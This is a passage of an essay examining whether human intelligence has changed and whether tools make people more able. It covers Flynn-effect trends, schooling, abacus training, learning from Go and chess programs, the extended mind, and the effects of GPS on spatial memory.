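In some countries scores have since fallen. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* compiles conscripts' test scores. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, especially among lower scorers, and started to fall in the early 2000s. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries on four continents.

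Some researchers blamed the fall in scores on genes, and others blamed immigration. The Finnish study suggested that people with lower scores were having more children. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested such explanations with the scores of more than 700,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the men born around 1975 and then fell. If the fall had come from a changing mix of families, brothers born years apart should have scored about the same on average, since they have the same parents and each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. But when they compared brothers, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the whole rise and the whole fall within families, which meant that something in Norway had changed between the childhoods of older and younger brothers.

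The comparison can't show what changed. One group of Norwegian researchers suggests that people now rely on digital devices for arithmetic, which would be a real loss of unaided ability, and that the vocabulary items are out of date, which would be a fault in the test.

Recent American results are mixed. In 2023 Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported on nearly 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores on verbal reasoning, pattern problems and number series fell, while scores on mentally rotating shapes rose. The adults were volunteers who found the test on the internet, so a change in who took it might account for part of the trend. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Dworak and colleagues also caution that a generation with higher scores isn't necessarily "smarter", so a generation with lower scores isn't necessarily less intelligent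 either.

### General intelligence or particular skills

The gains were uneven, which suggests that something narrower than general intelligence (*g*) was rising. According to Flynn's later figures, American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a subtest called Similarities, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. In Similarities, children say what two things have in common, for example a dog and a rabbit. Flynn imagined a child in 1900 answering that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer is true and sensible, but a child gets full marks for saying that both are mammals.

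Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles", sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Schools teach these habits and modern jobs reward them. This makes Chiang's rule of giving both people the same tools hard to apply, because a modern child without pen and paper still has mental tools such as the category "mammal".

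Psychologists say a test measures the same thing in two groups, or is measurement invariant, if two people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score on every subtest, whichever group they belong to. If only *g* had changed between 1950 and 1980, and it had risen, scores should have risen on every subtest, and most on those that depend most on *g*. If scores rose far more on pattern puzzles than a rise in *g* would predict, and hardly rose on vocabulary, then a person from 1980 would do better at the puzzles than a person from 1950 with the same *g*, and the puzzles would not compare the two fairly.

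Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied this check in 2004 to five pairs of samples from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. In the Estonian pair, the two groups of children had taken the same test about sixty years apart. Invariance failed in all five pairs, which means that changes in the underlying abilities alone could not account for the changes in scores. Part of the gain was specific to particular subtests. More familiarity with test puzzles, a greater willingness to guess, or better teaching of one skill could have this effect.

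Given this result, we can't infer from the raw gain whether *g* rose, or by how much. A gain confined to particular skills can still be real and useful. Someone who has learned to reason about hypothetical cases can do something new without any tool, even if the skill doesn't carry over to vocabulary. That might well be a small gain in intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts success across many environments.

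Declines in test scores need the same scrutiny as gains. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a recent analysis of the Norwegian conscript tests suggests that changes in the tests' properties, together with greater specialisation in people's abilities, may explain the trends better than a change in intelligence.

### A feedback loop in people

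The Flynn effect also created a puzzle for geneticists. In twin studies, genetic differences account for as much as 75% of the variance in adult IQ. That leaves 25% for the environment. Since IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the square root of 25% is one half, the environment has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Among Dutch conscripts, the environment alone seemed to have raised the average by 20 points between 1952 and 1982. The average environment would have had to improve by 20 ÷ 7.5, or about 2.7 standard deviations. The typical Dutchman of 1982 would have needed a better environment than over 99% of Dutchmen had in 1952.

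In 2001 the economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution, using basketball as an example. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game a little more, so he plays more often and improves. He gets onto the school team, where he has a coach and better opponents, and improves further. His small initial advantage has led him into an environment that makes it larger. Identical twins raised apart would start with the same advantage and both end up with coaches, so researchers comparing twins would attribute the effects of the coaching to genes.

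The argument is the same for intelligence. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more, joins a harder class and makes friends who read, and each of these raises the child's ability again. Suppose that the environment a person reaches after gaining one point of ability raises it by another *k* points. An initial push of *s* points then produces a total of

s + ks + k²s + k³s + … = s / (1 − k)

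as long as *k* is less than one. Here *k* is the feedback gain, meaning how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings about. With a push of 3 points and a *k* of 0.6, the first round adds 1.8 points, the second about 1.1 and the third about 0.6. The total approaches 7.5 and stops.

Dickens and Flynn added a second loop for society. When television made basketball popular in America, more people played and the general standard rose, so everyone had to play better to keep up. A person's ability therefore depends partly on the average ability of others. If each one-point rise in that average adds *m* points to everyone's ability, a push that reaches the whole population produces s / (1 − k − m). The table uses invented values to show the size of this effect.

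| Who receives the 3-point push | Feedback gain | Final gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 0.6 | 7.5 points |
| Everybody, with *m* at 0.25 | 0.85 | 20 points |
| Everybody, if *k* and *m* added up to 1 or more | 1 or more | No limit in the model |

A modest change that affects everyone, such as more demanding jobs, can therefore raise the average by 20 points even though genes appear to explain most of the differences between individuals. If the change does not last, the gain fades through the same loop. Dickens and Flynn thought this was why children often lose the IQ gains from preschool programmes after they leave. Scores would likewise fall in a society that demanded less mental work, although nobody has shown that this is why they fell in Norway.

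The model shows that large environmental gains are compatible with high heritability, but it doesn't establish that the gains arose this way, because researchers can't easily measure *k* and *m*, and different values would fit the same history. David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected in 2002 that such a process should also have spread people's scores further apart, which the data don't clearly show. In the simple version above, the spread stays the same if everyone gets the same push, but a real social change is unlikely to reach everyone equally.

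If Dickens and Flynn are roughly right that a person's ability improves their environment, which in turn improves their ability, this loop is a counterexample to Chiang's view that recursive improvement happens in civilisation but not in individual minds. But nothing in the record suggests that each improvement ever led to another at least as large. IQ scores rose by tens of points in a century, and then the rise slowed or reversed.

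### Inborn capacity and measured ability

Chiang says that people born ten thousand years ago had exactly the same ability to learn as people today. This is a reasonable assumption about inborn capacity, but "exactly" is stronger than the evidence supports. The brain-size data can't settle the question. The DNA data make some genetic change likely, at least in West Eurasia, but they don't show how large it was or what effect, if any, it had on people's ability to learn. Neither set of data suggests a change nearly large enough to explain the difference between a Stone Age village and a modern city. The data on Norwegian brothers make a genetic explanation unnecessary for the trend in scores over the past century.

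Human intelligence, as measured by tests, has changed since writing was invented. People tested in the late twentieth century, with no tool but a pencil, scored much higher than people of the same age had in the century's early decades. Scores can't have been rising at that rate for long, because 0.28 points a year over five thousand years would add up to 1,400 points. The gains coincided with mass schooling, smaller families, better health and office work, and researchers still dispute how much each contributed. The effect of schooling is the easiest to isolate, because governments have sometimes made one group of children stay in school longer than another. The extra time does appear to raise their scores.

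## Do tools leave people more able once the tool is put away?

Most people learn to use writing and numerals at school, so a rise in scores from extra schooling may partly be a lasting effect of these tools. For any tool, the questions are whether the benefit lasts and whether it spreads to different tasks, which psychologists call transfer. If practice at adding two-digit numbers makes someone better at adding three-digit numbers, that is near transfer. If it also improved their reading, that would be far transfer. A lasting gain without far transfer is a new skill, and only a gain that spreads widely looks like a rise in general intelligence (*g*).

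### Reading and writing

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears were there. Many of those who couldn't read refused to draw the conclusion, because they had never been there. Luria also showed one man a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which did not belong. The man kept all four, since the tools were useless without the log. When Luria said that someone else had left out the log, the man replied that this person probably had plenty of firewood.

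Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the answers Luria was looking for. But the Soviet government was introducing literacy classes, schools and collective farms at the same time, so Luria couldn't tell which had changed how people reasoned.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom could read and write without having gone to school. The Vai have their own script, which they invented in the nineteenth century. People learned it at home from a friend or relative and used it mostly for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read English at school, or learned Arabic by reciting the Qur'an, and many couldn't read at all.

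In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that people who could read only the Vai script generally did no better than non-readers at puzzles like Luria's. English schooling made the most difference, especially when people had to explain their reasoning. The benefits of the Vai script appeared in tasks that resembled its uses. Its readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it, which is a bit like writing a letter, and at understanding sentences that an examiner spoke one syllable at a time (each Vai character stands for a syllable). People who had memorised the Qur'an did better at recalling a list that grew by one word at each attempt.

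So reading and writing alone, at least as the Vai used them, improved particular skills. Scribner and Cole did not assign people to learn one script or another. A society that uses writing for science and law might also benefit more from it.

Learning to read changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten had never learned to read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In readers, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded strongly to written words. Even with no text in front of them, readers also responded more strongly to spoken sentences in a region that processes speech sounds. Most of these changes also appeared in the people who had learned as adults.

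Researchers had known of a matching change in behaviour for decades. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to drop the first sound of a spoken word. Those who had never learned to read mostly failed, while those who had taken literacy classes as adults mostly succeeded. Learning an alphabet seems to teach people to hear speech as a string of separate sounds, and they can still do it without a book. This effect is lasting but narrow, and neither study shows that literacy raises general intelligence.

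### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but they may have stayed in school because they were more able to begin with. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pools studies covering more than 600,000 people. The studies use three kinds of comparison to try to get around this problem.

| Who is compared | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
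| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the same score on an early test but different amounts of later education | 1.2 IQ points | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| People who did and didn't have to stay in school longer because the law changed | 2.1 IQ points | Applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points | No study followed the children into adulthood |

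The changes in the law are the easiest to interpret. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but some municipalities made the change earlier than others. Young men from both the earlier and later municipalities took the same test when they entered military service. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated from their scores that each extra year of school had added about 3.7 points.

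The birthday comparison gives the largest figure. Two children born a few weeks apart can be in different school years, so one has had an extra year of lessons at almost the same age. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic and science, compared with 3.8 on other tests, so part of it is knowledge of what schools teach. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used this method with 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and reasoning as well as acquired knowledge. The benefit did not depend on a child's family background.

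The smallest figure, which mostly concerns higher education, is also the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that even this estimate may be too high. Suppose two twelve-year-olds get the same score, but one was ill that day and is really more able. That child is more likely to go to university and to score well at sixty. A study that treats the early score as an exact measure of ability will wrongly attribute the later difference to university.

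Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that the gains from laws requiring longer schooling last, and are about as large in people around seventy as in eighteen-year-olds. These gains may outlast those from preschool programmes because longer schooling leads to more demanding jobs, which would keep Dickens and Flynn's feedback loop going.

The pooled studies mostly used single tests, so they can't show whether schooling raises *g*. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this in about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The data fitted better with schooling directly improving scores on some of the tests than with it raising *g*. So schooling seems to improve a collection of skills, though a broader one than the Vai script gave its readers.

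Teachers raise healthy children's IQ scores by a few points a year. If IQ scores count as a measure of intelligence, Chiang is wrong that nobody has been able to raise another person's intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect each additional year of school to add less, but they know of no rigorous study that has tested this. Nobody has shown that more school takes people far beyond the normal range.

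### An abacus in the head

Schooling mixes hundreds of tools and habits. The abacus is a single tool, and some people learn to use it without having one.

Each column of a Japanese abacus stands for a decimal place and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. To add 4 to 3, the user starts with three single beads in place. Only one is left, so the user brings in the five and takes away one single bead, leaving 5 + 2 = 7. To add 6 to 8, the user adds one bead in the next column to the left, worth ten, and takes 4 from the 8, leaving 14. With practice, these moves become routine. Students then put the abacus away and move the beads in their imagination.

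Abacus users do picture an abacus when they calculate without one. Talking at the same time badly disrupts mental arithmetic in untrained college students, but it disrupts abacus users less. Moving their hands for some other purpose disrupts abacus users much more. They also seem able to picture only three or four columns at once, about as many objects as people can usually hold in visual memory.

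Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary children can learn to calculate on an imagined abacus and what else the training does for them. They randomly assigned 204 children aged five to seven, at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, to two groups that each had three extra hours of mathematics a week for three years. One group used a real abacus and then an imagined one, while the other did standard exercises.

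By the end, the abacus group led by 0.60 standard deviations on the researchers' own arithmetic test, equivalent to 9 points on an IQ scale. The lead was smaller on two standardised tests, and on one of them it was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups did not differ reliably at the end on abstract pattern puzzles, mental rotation, spatial working memory or judging which of two sets of dots was larger. The abacus group had a small lead in verbal working memory, but most of it came from a rapid gain in the first year, before the children started on the imagined abacus.

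Despite the random assignment, the abacus group was already ahead on two of the four mathematics measures at the start. Barner and colleagues adjusted for this, but they want to see the result repeated before anyone relies on the size of the gain. The gain went mainly to children who began with better spatial working memory. Those in the lower half did about as well as they would have with ordinary lessons.

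I think this is about as clean an effect of a tool as anyone could hope to find.

 The device is gone and the children still calculate better, but hardly anything else about their thinking has changed.

Programs that train memory directly have the same difficulty with far transfer. In one popular exercise, a person watches squares light up one at a time and presses a key whenever the current position matches the one, say, three steps back. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of this exercise and found a gain in reasoning of about 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. A year later, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons covering many kinds of working-memory training. People got better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic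 over control groups that had also done some activity. People who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder, and comparing them with people who only waited can't rule this out.

School seems to improve working memory, so working memory isn't fixed. Perhaps a few weeks of one exercise are too short and too uniform to improve it the way years of varied lessons can.

### Learning from machines that play better

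Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Strong programs became widely available over the next year or so, and professionals began to train with them. Players can't consult a program during tournament games, so their tournament play shows what they have retained from that training.

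*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points lost by not playing the program's choice, so a move that gives a 52% chance of winning when the program's gives 55% scores 97. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

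After AlphaGo, players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Players memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice. It rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, although 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. The study has no control group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed, but the timing makes AI the most likely main cause.

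A newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), complicates the timing. It measures how much the different parts of the board depend on one another. The method places a stone at random, uses KataGo to see which groups and contested areas change their prospects together, and combines these links into one number, called strategic tension. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights. In professional games, it was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise.

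AlphaGo can't have started the rise in tension, which began eight years earlier, though weaker Go programs were improving by then. High tension also doesn't imply skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce more than almost any other kind of play. Cerioli and colleagues argue that the tension in modern professional games comes from coordinating the whole board rather than from the close fighting seen in beginners' games. Their data are good evidence that the style of play has changed, but Shin and colleagues' move scores are better evidence that the players improved.

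In chess, researchers have tried more deliberately to teach people what a program has learned. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the plans it chose from the inferior ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

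They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. One concept involved a bishop move that tempts Black to advance a pawn one square. The move looks pointless because the bishop then retreats, but the pawn's new position later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved. All four improved. The largest improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

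The researchers call this a proof of concept. The study had only four participants, no comparison group, and no follow-up test months later. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have simply learned to look for strange moves.

Showing solutions works for grandmasters, who can often see the idea for themselves, but most players need an explanation. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found that language models are surprisingly poor at giving one, because they tend to describe what is on the board instead of an idea that would help in other positions. Their method nearly tripled the models' average score for explanations, but the score doesn't measure whether people learn from them.

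The Go and chess results show that a machine can improve the play of experts who were already near the top of human ability, in games that people had studied for centuries. None of these studies tested whether the players got better at anything else, and the research on transfer gives little reason to expect that they did.

### Whether the tool is part of the mind

All of this measures the person without the tool. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, thought that was the wrong unit to measure. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he described a system of a person together with language, artefacts, methods and training. He wanted to improve what the whole system could do with complex problems, and said this did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence.

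To show how much a tool matters, Engelbart taped a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. Their writing became slow and clumsy. If pencils had always been like that, he suggested, people would have written far less and might have organised their thoughts differently. He also proposed that researchers build tools for their own work first, so they could build the next tools faster. This loop of improvement depends on people and their equipment together, as it does in Chiang's civilisation.

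Unlike Engelbart, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of the mind. *The Extended Mind* (1998) imagines two people who want to see an exhibition. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. Like Perkins, they don't think it matters that the notebook is outside his head.

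Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. A library book that he might look at one day does not meet these conditions, nor does a sheet of paper that someone happens to find for a long multiplication.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto's notebook can affect his thinking without being part of his mind, just as coffee can. They also argued that marks on paper mean something only because people agree on what they mean, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Human memory also shows patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, so it is doubtful that one science could cover both.

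Clark replies that his argument rests on the job the notebook does, not on the connection alone. The notebook stores addresses, which coffee doesn't do. This answers the first objection better than the other two, which depend on what one thinks a mind is. No experiment with Otto would settle whether a mental state must have meaning of its own or must work like human memory in detail.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources is basic to human nature, and that this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and he expects personalised AI to make this routine. A chatbot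 fits the original conditions less well than a notebook does, because Otto wrote his own entries and can trust them, while a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, some of them false.

If Clark is right, a tool can make a person more intelligent without changing the brain, by becoming part of the mind. Otto has a better memory with his notebook than without it, and taking it away would injure his mind. Chiang's rule of comparing people with the same tools assumes instead that a tool can change hands without changing anyone's mind. On Clark's view, giving Inga and Otto identical notebooks, or taking Otto's away, changes one of the minds we want to compare.

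The imagined abacus, like Flynn's abstract categories, is a problem for the rule even if the mind is confined to the brain. An examiner can't give an untrained child the three years of practice a trained child has had, so by Chiang's test the trained child's advantage is a real difference between them, although only in arithmetic.

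## Do navigation aids weaken the sense of direction?

Children who learn to calculate on an abacus keep some of the skill when they no longer have one. A phone that gives directions could have the opposite effect, because its user can arrive without learning anything about the route. The phone finds its position with the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of satellites, and an app plans the route and announces each turn. Relying on the app is an example of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, handing part of a mental task to something outside the head.

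### Two ways of finding a route

Suppose someone walks to work past a church and a pharmacy. They might learn where the church, the pharmacy and the office lie in relation to one another, forming a mental map they can use to find another way if roadworks close a street. Or they might learn a series of turns, such as left at the church and right at the pharmacy. Following the turns soon becomes automatic, but it fails when a street on the route is closed.

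*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) summarises the evidence that navigating by mental map and navigating by learned turns rely on different parts of the brain. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that also supports memory for events. Learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to the hippocampal system impairs map learning but spares learned turns, and damage to the caudate system does the reverse.

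Turn-by-turn guidance seems to make little use of mental maps or learned turns. A driver doesn't need to know where the pharmacy is or remember turning there, because the voice gives the instruction at the right moment. Dahmani and Bohbot think that obeying instructions resembles following learned turns, and that exercising this habit system so often might weaken the use of mental maps. But following learned turns requires remembering them, unlike following spoken instructions.

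### Learning a route with and without guidance

In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At each destination, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the shape of the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group with no aid. They also walked further and stopped more often than either other group, but were about as likely to reach the destination.

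The group with no aid had an advantage because they were seeing each route for the second time, so the paper map is a fairer comparison. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers gave three reasons why GPS did worse than paper: people were not used to the device, its screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination, and it encouraged them to look down instead of around. The first two reasons apply much less to a modern phone. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, describes a later study in which Ishikawa compared GPS with paper maps again. The GPS users still took longer, but they estimated directions just as accurately.

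Guidance can also help people on a journey while reducing what they learn from it. In 2012 Stefan Münzer and colleagues found that people with route guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass display, but learned less about the layout of the place. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* reports that people whose tool showed the route just followed it, and later recognised fewer scenes from the walk than people who had to plan their own route on a paper map.

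Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, studied brain activity during the two kinds of journey. They trained 24 people in the streets of Soho, London, and scanned their brains the next day while they watched ten filmed journeys through the area. On five of these, the participants had to choose at each junction the shortest way to a destination. On the other five, the researchers asked them not to navigate and told them which button to press.

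When participants who were navigating for themselves entered a new street, activity at the back of the right hippocampus rose or fell with the change in the number of connecting streets. This is what we'd expect if the brain were recalling the possible ways ahead. When a detour forced them to find another way, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, increased with the number of streets they had to consider. The researchers found no reliable evidence of either link when participants only followed instructions.

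These results support the idea that people who follow instructions make little use of their mental map, even when they have one. But Javadi and colleagues measured brain activity during a single session, so the scans can't show whether years of following instructions do any harm.

### Guidance that leaves some of the work to the traveller

If GPS users learn less because the device makes every decision, a device that makes fewer decisions should let them learn more. In 2021 Gregory Clemenson and colleagues tested a system that plays a sound through headphones that seems to come from the direction of the destination, leaving walkers to choose their own streets. These walkers formed more accurate mental maps than people who followed turn-by-turn directions.

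*This is not the way* (Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg, 2025) reports that giving people in virtual reality a constant sense of overall direction, as a compass would, did not improve their learning of the environment, so extra information alone may not be enough. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) concludes from earlier work that aids designed to help people learn a mental map seem able to improve navigation while preserving spatial memory. The loss of learning therefore depends partly on the design of the device, though drivers in a hurry may still prefer one that requires no thought.

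### Years of using GPS

Someone who follows a phone's directions across Leeds and can't retrace the route lacks knowledge of Leeds, which a few trips without the phone would probably provide. If years of following directions made that person slower to learn any new town, they would have lost some of their ability to navigate unaided, which is more serious and harder to demonstrate.

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for this second kind of loss. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and interviewed them to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use. In one test, participants stood at the centre of a virtual maze with twelve paths, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. They saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could do this by learning where the object lay among the landmarks,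 or by learning a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids".

The researchers then rearranged the pairs, so a path once on the left might now be on the right. The objects stayed where they were. People with a mental map could still find them, while people relying on the rule went the wrong way.

Participants with more GPS experience did slightly worse in the first round after the change (a correlation of −0.22). In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). A correlation of −0.22 means GPS experience accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations between GPS habits and navigation, and 16 were significant by their test. Chance alone would produce about three, but many of the measures overlap, so a fluke in one could easily appear in several others.

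About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a second test. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or couldn't be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more in map drawing (−0.52) and in the second round after the paths changed (−0.68), though with so few people the true value of the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.91 and −0.10. The researchers' main measure of whether people used a mental map, which combines the two rounds, showed no reliable link with hours of GPS use.

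### Poor navigators may use GPS more

The correlation could be due to reverse causation, since people who get lost easily have a good reason to use GPS. But participants who used GPS more did not rate their own sense of direction any lower, so Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS probably caused the decline.

This reply works only if people's ratings reflect how well they navigate. In the study's first maze, people who rated themselves highly did worse after the paths changed, and in the second, the ratings were unrelated to performance. The ratings therefore can't rule out that poor navigators used GPS more. Other studies also tend to find that people who use GPS more rate their sense of direction lower.

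An experiment could separate cause from effect by randomly assigning people to use GPS or avoid it for several years. In the closest study so far, *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) asked 17 people to use glasses with built-in GPS for three months, while 16 others walked without GPS. The groups were not assigned at random, and who got the glasses depended partly on who was willing to wear them. At the end of the three months, the researchers found no effect on people's ability to find their way around a virtual city without a map.

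Brain scans suggested that, in people who wore the glasses, activity in the hippocampus had become slightly less coordinated with activity in some other regions. But six of the 63 such tests for the right hippocampus passed the threshold, when chance alone would produce about three. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. The wearers had also used the GPS for only about 33 hours on average, so the study could have missed a slower effect.

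### The evidence taken together

Miola and colleagues found 23 studies of GPS and navigation, and could pool results from 18 of them.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of a place, for example from drawing a map | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Success in finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| People's own rating of their sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |

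The first figure combines experiments on learning a place with GPS and studies of people's everyday habits. Of the six experiments in the review, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one of the two experiments where GPS users learned more, they could still use the GPS during the test. The studies of everyday habits all found a negative link, but this may be because people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more.

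Nearly all the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using the device. They therefore measured what Salomon and colleagues call effects "with" a technology, which occur during use, rather than effects "of" it, which remain afterward. Miola and colleagues rated about 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They suspect that causation runs both ways, with weak navigators relying on GPS and then losing practice.

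A larger study has since tested 895 drivers aged 65 and over (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*). More frequent GPS users rated their own sense of direction lower, but they did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. We would expect this if people who lack confidence turn to GPS, although drivers of this age learned to find their way long before it existed. GPS users also drove more, typically 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among people who did poorly on one of the orientation tests, GPS users drove more than non-users, so the device may help some older people stay independent.

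Hours of use may also be too crude a measure. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that little research exists on how people use these devices. A driver who studies the route first and keeps the phone as a backup gets practice that a driver who obeys every instruction does not.

There is fairly good evidence that people often learn less about a place when a device directs them through it. The evidence that years of guidance make people worse at learning new places is much weaker, although the claim is plausible. None of these studies shows a fall in general intelligence. Dahmani and Bohbot gave their participants a non-verbal intelligence test and two memory tests, and the average scores of the 13 who returned had not changed, though that is too few people to rule out a wider decline.

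### London taxi drivers

If disuse weakens a skill, practice should strengthen it. To get a licence for central London, taxi drivers must learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which often takes four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned the brains of trainees of average IQ before and after this training. The study began with 79 trainees, 39 of whom qualified, and 31 people who were not training. Grey matter volume at the back of the hippocampus grew in the trainees who qualified, but not in those who failed or in the people who never trained.

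Earlier studies had found that taxi drivers have a larger posterior hippocampus than other people, but people with this kind of brain may have been more likely to become taxi drivers. Scans of the same people before and after training show that the difference can develop during training. They don't show that anyone could develop this difference, because the trainees who qualified may have studied harder, or their brains may have changed more easily.

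London taxi drivers' expertise also helps them in other towns, which is an example of near transfer. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* found that they followed routes through an unfamiliar town more accurately than other people did. But they sometimes do worse on other kinds of memory test. The same paper found that they took longer than other people to learn where sixteen objects belong on a table. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* reports that taxi drivers were better at judging which of two London landmarks was closer to a third, but remembered fewer pairs of words.

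There may be a physical trade-off too. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* describes a comparison in which drivers with more years in the job had a larger posterior hippocampus but a smaller anterior one. The drivers became better at navigation but showed no sign of becoming more intelligent in general. Growth from years of intensive study also doesn't imply that using GPS shrinks ordinary drivers' brains, since most of them never learned 25,000 streets.

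### Deaths from Alzheimer's disease

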